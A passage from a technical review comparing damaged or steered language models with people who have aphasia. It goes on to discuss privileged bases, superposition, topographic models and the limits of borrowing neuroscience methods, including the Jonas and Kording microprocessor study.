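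| Repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

People with aphasia had far more problems with meaning, grammar and fluency than damaged language models, whose main problems were repetition and drifting off topic. In the full comparison, trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of human texts and 0.3% of model outputs.

The last column shows that intact models repeated themselves and drifted off topic almost as often as damaged ones, so the damage did not cause most of these symptoms. The models always output the most probable next token, which makes repetition more likely. Many lesions also had very little effect, whereas most of the people had been diagnosed with aphasia. It would be fairer to compare people only with models that had lost a similar amount of ability.

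Symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set of texts marked by speech-language pathologists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

### Why a matching diagnosis is weak evidence

Some lesions still resembled some diagnoses more than others. Roll and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity:

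similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a lists the symptom rates for a diagnosis and b lists those for a kind of lesion, each measured relative to an average. A value of 1 means that the two patterns have the same shape. Anomic aphasia was most similar to damage to the key matrix (0.81), Broca's aphasia to damage to the gate matrix (0.67), and Wernicke's aphasia to damage to the up matrix (0.59). Only the first match remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the pattern for key matrix damage also had a similarity of 0.70 to the pattern for people without aphasia.

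The measure does not depend on the size of the deviations, so a lesion whose deviations are a tenth the size of a patient's can still score 1. One diagnosis will also always be closest, even if none fits well. The diagnoses are broad, and people with the same one can have quite different symptoms.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* addresses part of this problem by training a classifier on patients' speech, normal speech and a separate class of "model scrambles", such as word loops and stray brackets. The study used this classifier to search for attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) whose removal made a model sound aphasic. The search found suitable sets of heads in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. The method from an earlier study, *Emergent modularity in large language models*, succeeded in only two of 42 attempts and never produced Broca-like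 or Wernicke-like text.

But the researchers searched for each lesion using a single task, such as telling the story of Cinderella, and the type of aphasia did not carry over to other prompts. On those prompts, models with Broca or Wernicke lesions showed the intended type in only one of 184 answers, though their language was still impaired. The two kinds of lesion also overlapped, with a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion also appearing in the larger one. These results are poor evidence that each type of aphasia comes from losing a separate part of the model.

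Steering worked better: the researchers took the difference between the model's activity on patients' transcripts and on normal ones, and added a pattern calculated from it to the model's activity. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type of aphasia in 44 of 76 Broca-steered answers and 44 of 77 Wernicke-steered ones. A model can therefore represent a style of aphasic speech without having a part whose removal produces it.

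### Matching individual patients

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to match 278 individual patients without using diagnostic labels. They tested LLaVA 1.6, a language model that accepts images, on a clinical picture-naming test with 175 pictures. They damaged one layer at a time by adding random noise to its weights. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, amount of noise and share of units affected, with 50 random draws for each. They sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning, invented word and no response.

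For 97.8% of patients, at least one of these 200,000 runs matched the patient's counts in six or more categories, within the variation expected when a person retakes the test. Searching so many runs makes a match much easier to find. With only five randomly chosen settings per patient, 34.9% of patients had a match, compared with 25.8% for artificial results that kept the rate of each category but removed the relationships between them. The model's pattern of errors therefore resembles that of patients more than chance predicts, but by much less than a reader would infer from the 97.8% figure.

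The match did not depend on finding selective units. When Yang and colleagues restricted the damage to units chosen with a localizer, the share of patients matched hardly changed. The model rarely replaced a word with a similar-sounding real word. Patients who mainly made that error did so in about 38% of their responses, but the model did so in only about 8%, even in its most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues state that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms.

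The effects of depth also differed from those in Roll and colleagues' study. Invented words were most common after damage to late layers in LLaVA and to early layers in the text-only models. The link between depth and symptoms may therefore depend on the task, the model or the kind of damage.

### Using an AI model to score symptoms

Roll and colleagues' results depend on how well Gemini recognises symptoms. They measured its agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa:

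κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 for the six symptoms most associated with feed-forward damage. A second AI scorer, Gemma 4, agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of judgements, but its kappa was only 0.46 because most symptoms are absent from most texts, so chance alone would produce about 88% agreement. A third scorer, from the Qwen family, agreed with Gemini barely more often than expected by chance.

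Gemma's scores also differed between attention and feed-forward damage, but the symptoms behind this tended to differ in the opposite direction. Simple measures of the text that needed no AI scorer, such as the share of different words, also separated the two kinds of damage. The evidence that the two kinds differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for any account of which symptoms each one causes.

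An AI scorer may also mistake a machine failure for aphasia. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, experts labelled 77 steered answers as scrambles, and an AI judge gave a matching label to only 23 of them. If Gemini makes the same mistake, damaged models will look more like patients than they are. That bias would not explain the large differences Roll and colleagues found.

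### Why larger models showed fewer symptoms

Damaging a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B produced no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, setting 25% of the gate weights to zero caused repetition loops in 41% of outputs, while doing the same to the key matrices caused them in only 2%.

Redundancy is a likely reason, as it was for single units in image networks. Later layers can probably make up for one damaged layer more easily than for several. But redundancy does not protect every part equally. Other researchers have made large models produce repetitive noise by removing a handful of critical neurons.

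Size may not be the only reason the 7B model showed fewer symptoms. It also came from a different family and had been trained to follow instructions. Among the smaller models, those with this training had 81% fewer symptoms than those without it. Roll and colleagues tested only 12 kinds of damage on the 7B model, so they may also have missed its most vulnerable layers.

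## How far differences in construction limit the comparison

Damaged language models may differ from people with aphasia because researchers damaged them in unrealistic ways, or because the two systems are too different for the comparison to work. Unlike the units of a standard language model, brain cells sit in fixed places, signal over time, must use little energy and keep changing their connections throughout life. But Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that surprisingly few biological details affect how a brain solves a task. A more basic problem is that a selective unit may exist only because of the axes a researcher chose to measure.

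### How a rotation removes selectivity

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit A is 1 when a picture contains a face, and unit B is 1 when the picture shows an outdoor scene. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

A′ = (A − B)/√2 and B′ = (A + B)/√2

| Picture | A | B | A′ | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Face indoors | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Empty landscape | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
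| Face outdoors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The new units contain the same information, and the next layer can recover A exactly by computing (A′ + B′)/√2. But neither new unit responds to faces alone, because the setting changes its value as much as a face does. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the general form for two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂:

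f(x) = W₂W₁x = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x

Here O is any rotation. Since O⁻¹ undoes it, the network produces the same output whether or not its individual units are selective.

Many methods for comparing networks with brains cannot detect such a change. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that popular methods analyse the geometry of a population's activity and disregard the tuning of its neurons. In the example, the distance between a face indoors and an empty landscape is 1.41 for both pairs of units.

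A non-linearity applied to each unit separately makes the network treat some axes differently from others. Researchers call these axes a privileged basis. For example, if the layer replaces negative values with zero, A and B stay the same, but A′ changes from −0.71 to 0 for an empty landscape. The next layer then computes a face value of (0 + 0.71)/√2 = 0.5, when it should be 0 because the picture contains no face.

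That still does not explain why a special axis should correspond to a recognisable category. Whittington and Dorrell's explanation is that firing rates cannot be negative and that spikes use energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron needs a constant added to keep its activity from going below zero. If each neuron represents one quantity, the constant is 1, and the average squared activity, summed over the pair, is 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 2.67. If both neurons mix the quantities, as A′ and B′ do, their activity ranges from −1.41 to 1.41, so the constant has to be 1.41 and the total rises to 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 4.67, or 75% more.

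Whether separate neurons save energy depends on the inputs. If two quantities are never extreme at the same time, so that their sizes never add up to more than 1, neurons that respond to both have a smaller range of activity and use less energy. In a simulation described in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), networks had to represent what an object was and where it was. With non-negative activity and an energy penalty, they developed separate groups of neurons for the two. Without these constraints, each neuron responded to both.

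Measurements on trained networks also suggest that single units are not arbitrary. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks with different designs and training images and found that their units' tuning agreed more than chance would predict. This result rules out completely arbitrary axes, but it is much weaker than finding the same units in every network.

### Axes that come from the training method

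Each MLP neuron in a language model has its own non-linearity, but residual-stream coordinates have none. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through a full weight matrix, so an experimenter can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied such a rotation to a model with 200 million parameters, after changing its rescaling step to one that rotation does not affect. The rotation barely changed the model's prediction error.

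This is a serious problem for studies that look for language units among these coordinates. A rotation could spread the selectivity of AlKhamissi and colleagues' units across the whole stream without changing the model's output. A direction in the stream, such as the difference between the average activity for sentences and for non-words, is safer to study because it rotates with the stream and keeps its effect.

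Even so, trained models do favour some coordinates. In a typical layer of the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached values above 6 in size. They measured this tendency with kurtosis, which indicates how much a set of values is dominated by extremes:

kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ / s⁴

where m is the mean of the values and s their standard deviation. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates would follow a normal distribution, with a kurtosis of 3. A single value of 20 among 1,279 ordinary ones with a standard deviation of 1 raises it to about 74.

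A coordinate can stand out for reasons that have nothing to do with language. The cause seems to be Adam, the method most language models use to adjust their weights in training. Adam scales the adjustment to each weight separately, so its results depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with a simpler method that treats all directions alike. Kurtosis rose more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed normal with the simpler method. Both models reached the same prediction error, though the second needed about 16 times as many steps.

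In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) found that such axes can still be useful for predicting brain activity. They predicted one person's fMRI responses to photographs from the activity of image networks, then refitted the prediction using only the units with the largest weights. In several networks, a small set of original units predicted the responses better than an equally small set from a randomly rotated copy, which would not be expected if the axes were arbitrary. These results included transformer layers whose outputs pass through no non-linearity.

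Training mattered as well as design. Transformers with the same architecture had more specialised units when trained on captions or unlabelled images than when trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Robinson and Bonner suggest that learning might also help explain specialised neurons in brains. Their evidence is indirect, because a voxel averages thousands of neurons, and their data came from only one person.

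### More features than neurons

Choosing the right axes is not enough if a layer represents more features than it has units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls this superposition: a layer with n dimensions represents many more than n features, each as a direction. Two units can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

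To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only feature 1 is present, this gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. If features 1 and 2 are both present, it gives 0.5 for each of them. If all three are present, they cancel out and all the results are 0. The arrangement therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. The first unit is polysemantic because it responds to all three features, although each feature has its own direction.

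Neurons in the cortex also respond to several things at once, but this may serve a different purpose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines mixed selectivity as a response to combinations of task variables. Suppose a monkey should press a lever for a red light under rule 1 and for a green light under rule 2, but not otherwise. No weighted sum of a "red" neuron and a "rule 1" neuron can separate the two cases where it should press from the two where it should not. If one neuron responds to "red under rule 1" and another to "green under rule 2", adding their activity is enough.

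Mixed selectivity of this kind gives later cells more combinations to use, whereas superposition saves space but causes interference. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that neuroscientists value mixed selectivity for its flexibility, while researchers who study networks tend to see polysemantic units as an obstacle. A list of what a unit responds to cannot show whether the unit reflects mixed selectivity or superposition. The 2026 survey recommends also specifying how often features occur together, how later stages may read them and what the system has to compute.

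Wu and colleagues steered a model towards Paris, which is good evidence that a direction represents Paris. It is not proof that the model lacks room for all its features, because a model with plenty of room could also spread each feature over many units.

Superposition can also make a comparison of units underestimate how much two systems have in common, because the systems may represent the same features but pack them into their units differently. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) analyses this effect and tests it on image networks, but not on brain recordings. It also notes, as a reason for doubt, that the tuning of face cells is strikingly similar across individuals and even species, which suggests that the brain reliably has neurons dedicated to some important features. Superposition may therefore explain poor matches for obscure features better than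 poor matches for faces.

### Small circuits of MLP neurons

Because neurons can be polysemantic, many researchers instead study features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a much longer list of mostly zero values. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that this is not always necessary. They looked for the smallest circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that could choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation.

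Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of the coordinates that MLP blocks write to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues attribute this difference to the non-linearity that acts on each neuron. The difference is the strongest evidence that MLP neurons are a better unit than output coordinates. With an improved attribution method, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for almost normal performance, as few as with autoencoder features.

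The researchers also traced how an instruction-trained version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

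A circuit can be small without its neurons being category-selective. The 200 neurons are enough for the narrow task of choosing between verb forms, but each may also contribute to unrelated tasks. An automatic system generated the descriptions, and the group labelled "state" did not change the model's top answer at any strength the researchers tried.

### Giving units a position

Units in a standard transformer have no spatial arrangement, so shuffling the MLP neurons in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the model's output. In a brain, long connections take up space and use energy, which favours placing cells with similar responses close together.

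Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, added positions to a model similar to GPT-2 small. They placed the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward block on a 28 by 28 grid and trained the model to minimise

prediction error + 2.5 × Σ ½(1 − corr(r, d))

For each pair of units, r contains the correlation between their activations and d contains the inverse of their distance. The penalty, summed over the blocks, is lower when nearby units respond similarly. The researchers also trained a model without the penalty for comparison.

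TopoLM developed clusters of units that preferred sentences to non-words, as well as clusters for verbs and nouns. Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's I, which is close to 0 for a random arrangement and 1 for perfect clustering:

| Measure | Without positions | With positions |
|---|---|---|
| Verb–noun clustering, single units | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Verb–noun clustering, blurred like a brain scan | 0.60 | 0.81 |
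| Accuracy on grammar (BLiMP) | 76% | 71% |
| Score on broader understanding (GLUE) | 65% | 68% |
| Correlation with brain responses | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In human brain scans, verb–noun clustering was 0.96. Blurring alone raised the ordinary model's clustering from 0.11 to 0.60, because each simulated voxel shares signals with its neighbours. Some of the clustering in brain scans could come from the same effect.

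The penalty directly rewards clusters but does not specify what they should respond to, so their content is more informative than their appearance. The verb–noun clustering was strong for concrete words (0.80) but weak for abstract ones (0.23), which agrees with an earlier brain-imaging study. *Topoformer* (2025), a model that restricts units to local connections, shows that clustering alone does not guarantee such a match. Rathi and colleagues found that its responses to verbs and nouns varied smoothly across the grid, but found no clusters with a reliable preference for either.

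Giving TopoLM's units positions made its layout more like the brain's but did not make its responses better at predicting brain activity. People's language areas respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, but neither TopoLM nor the model without positions did. A standard model's lack of layout therefore does not explain every mismatch between its responses and the brain's. TopoLM is still very different from a sheet of cortex because each block has a separate map. Rathi and colleagues note that this limits its use for simulating electrical stimulation, because the current would stop at the edge of one map.

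### Time, learning and recovery

Other features of the brain are harder to add to a standard model. Face cells can change how they encode faces within a fraction of a second, whereas a neuron in a transformer has only one value for each token. Networks with feedback do not have this limit, so it affects comparisons with only some artificial networks.

Recovery affects what a lesion can show. After a stroke, a person may relearn lost skills over months as other parts of the brain take over some of the damaged area's functions. A language model's weights stay fixed after ablation unless someone trains it again. He and colleagues note that models can still "self-repair", meaning that other components compensate for a disabled one. This happens immediately and uses abilities the model already had. Training the damaged model further before testing it would make the comparison with long-term patients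 fairer.

Brains and networks may also learn differently. Researchers still debate whether the brain uses anything like backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. He et al. suggest that if biological learning depends more on local signals, it may produce more clearly separated parts. Functions would then be easier to localise in brains than in networks, even if both performed the same task in a similar way.

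Whittington and Dorrell reply to the general objection by separating details that restrict how a brain can solve a problem from details that only keep the brain working. They expect ion channels, dendrites and the exact timing of spikes to matter little in most cases. They cite simple models that leave out these details and still explain how some animals keep track of their heading and how dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward.

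Their argument is weakest for the categories that most studies of selectivity examine, because it draws mainly on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where researchers have a clearer idea of what the brain computes. They acknowledge that vision and language lack such precise descriptions, and they describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

### The argument from convergence

Differences in construction can also make a likeness more impressive. If two systems that work differently both separate faces from objects, or language from arithmetic, the separation may suit the task. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah, who studies the inner workings of networks, uses "universality" to mean that the same features appear in different networks. Some of these features also resemble ones known from neuroscience.

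*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that image networks develop units selective for faces, places and food without any information about the biological importance of these categories. That importance is therefore not needed to explain why units become selective for a category, although it may still contribute in brains.

The argument's strength depends on how likely a network would be to specialise even if the separation did not suit the task. Suppose the probability that a network specialises is 0.8 if the separation suits the task and 0.2 if it does not. Finding specialisation then multiplies the odds that the separation suits the task by four. If something else the systems share raises the 0.2 to 0.6, the odds rise by only a third.

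In language models, that shared influence could be human writing. People write about arithmetic, computer code and other people's feelings in different words and formats, and some of these differences may reflect how human brains divide the work. A model could learn these divisions from the text even if another arrangement would work just as well. Armstrong and colleagues similarly explain language-specific neurons by the different tokens that languages use. Xu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in vision by removing faces from the training images. In an equivalent language experiment, researchers could use the same vocabulary and format for arithmetic and social stories, then test whether the model still uses separate neurons for them.

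The choice of tasks can also make a model look more brain-like than it is. Han and colleagues chose their tasks to represent four brain networks. The four groups they found show that the neurons distinguish these tasks, but a sample of four distinct kinds of task would produce four groups even if other tasks fell between them. A better test would use many tasks chosen without reference to the brain, including mixed ones such as working out a fair price for an angry customer.

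If networks and brains independently converged on specialisation, that would be better evidence that it suits a task under constraints both systems share than that the task requires it. In the simulations of what and where, the same task produced separate or mixed neurons depending on the constraints, and Leavitt and Morcos trained networks that classified images well with units that were much less selective. A failure to converge would not show that brain-like specialisation is useless, because different mechanisms can perform the same function.

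### Using the methods without the likeness

Researchers can use neuroscience's methods on a language model even if it does not resemble a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists six reasons why his work is easier than a neuroscientist's:

- He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes.
- He knows the strength of every connection as well as where it leads.
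- Many units share the same weights, so there are fewer different ones to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of one image network, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1.
- He can start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a neuron, which helps to separate what the neuron detects from what merely accompanies it.
- He can switch off any neuron or edit a single connection.
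- Other researchers can study exactly the same network.

Olah adds that the work raises fewer ethical concerns than experiments on animals. Two of the advantages are smaller for language models. A transformer uses the same weights for every token, but Llama-3.1-8B still has hundreds of thousands of different MLP neurons. Text consists of separate tokens, so an experimenter cannot adjust it as smoothly as the pixels of an image. Researchers also cannot share a model if its developer allows access only through an online service.

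These advantages affect which neuroscience methods are worth borrowing. Neuroscientists use short localizers partly because scanner time is expensive and they cannot switch off each cell in turn. Network researchers can test far more stimuli and directly measure the effect of changing a unit. But held-out tests, matched controls and double dissociations are just as useful in networks, because they guard against errors that more data does not remove.

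He and his colleagues recommend borrowing a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the steps it uses and the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register adds numbers, may do so digit by digit in decimal, and may use gears or electronic circuits. For subject–verb agreement, a claim at the first level would be that a model writes grammatical sentences, at the second that it finds the subject and matches the verb to it, and at the third that particular neurons do this. Finding selective units supports at most the third claim. Two systems could both have such units but use them in different steps, or take the same steps with very different units.

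It is not always easy to separate what a system computes from the steps it uses. Some image networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. One researcher could say that both recognise objects but use different steps, while another could say that they compute different things. Whether a network does the same thing as the brain can therefore depend on how broadly someone describes the task.

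### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Methods borrowed from neuroscience can also fail for the same reasons they fail in the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on a system that engineers fully understand, a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers and game consoles. The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors and ran the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

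The researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that many programs use, so it would be careless to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". With only three games tested, a general-purpose part can look specific because the other two games happen not to depend on it.

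Measuring selectivity was misleading too. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of those they examined was directly involved in setting that brightness. The relationship probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain. Engineers designed the chip from identical parts, whereas brains have many types of neuron and more specialised regions. Language models, unlike the chip, learn their connections, so they may develop parts that serve a narrow purpose. Their chip experiment shows that selectivity and lesions can suggest a false function, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in brains or language models.

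Jonas and Kording argue that lesioning the chip would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as addition, instead of running a whole game. By the same reasoning, lesion studies of language models would benefit from closely matched tasks that differ in one step, along with a wide range of other tasks to test whether the damage is specific. They also recommend trying methods first on systems whose workings are already known. Researchers could build a small network with a known division of labour and check whether a localizer finds it, then repeat the test on a network that performs the same tasks without that division.
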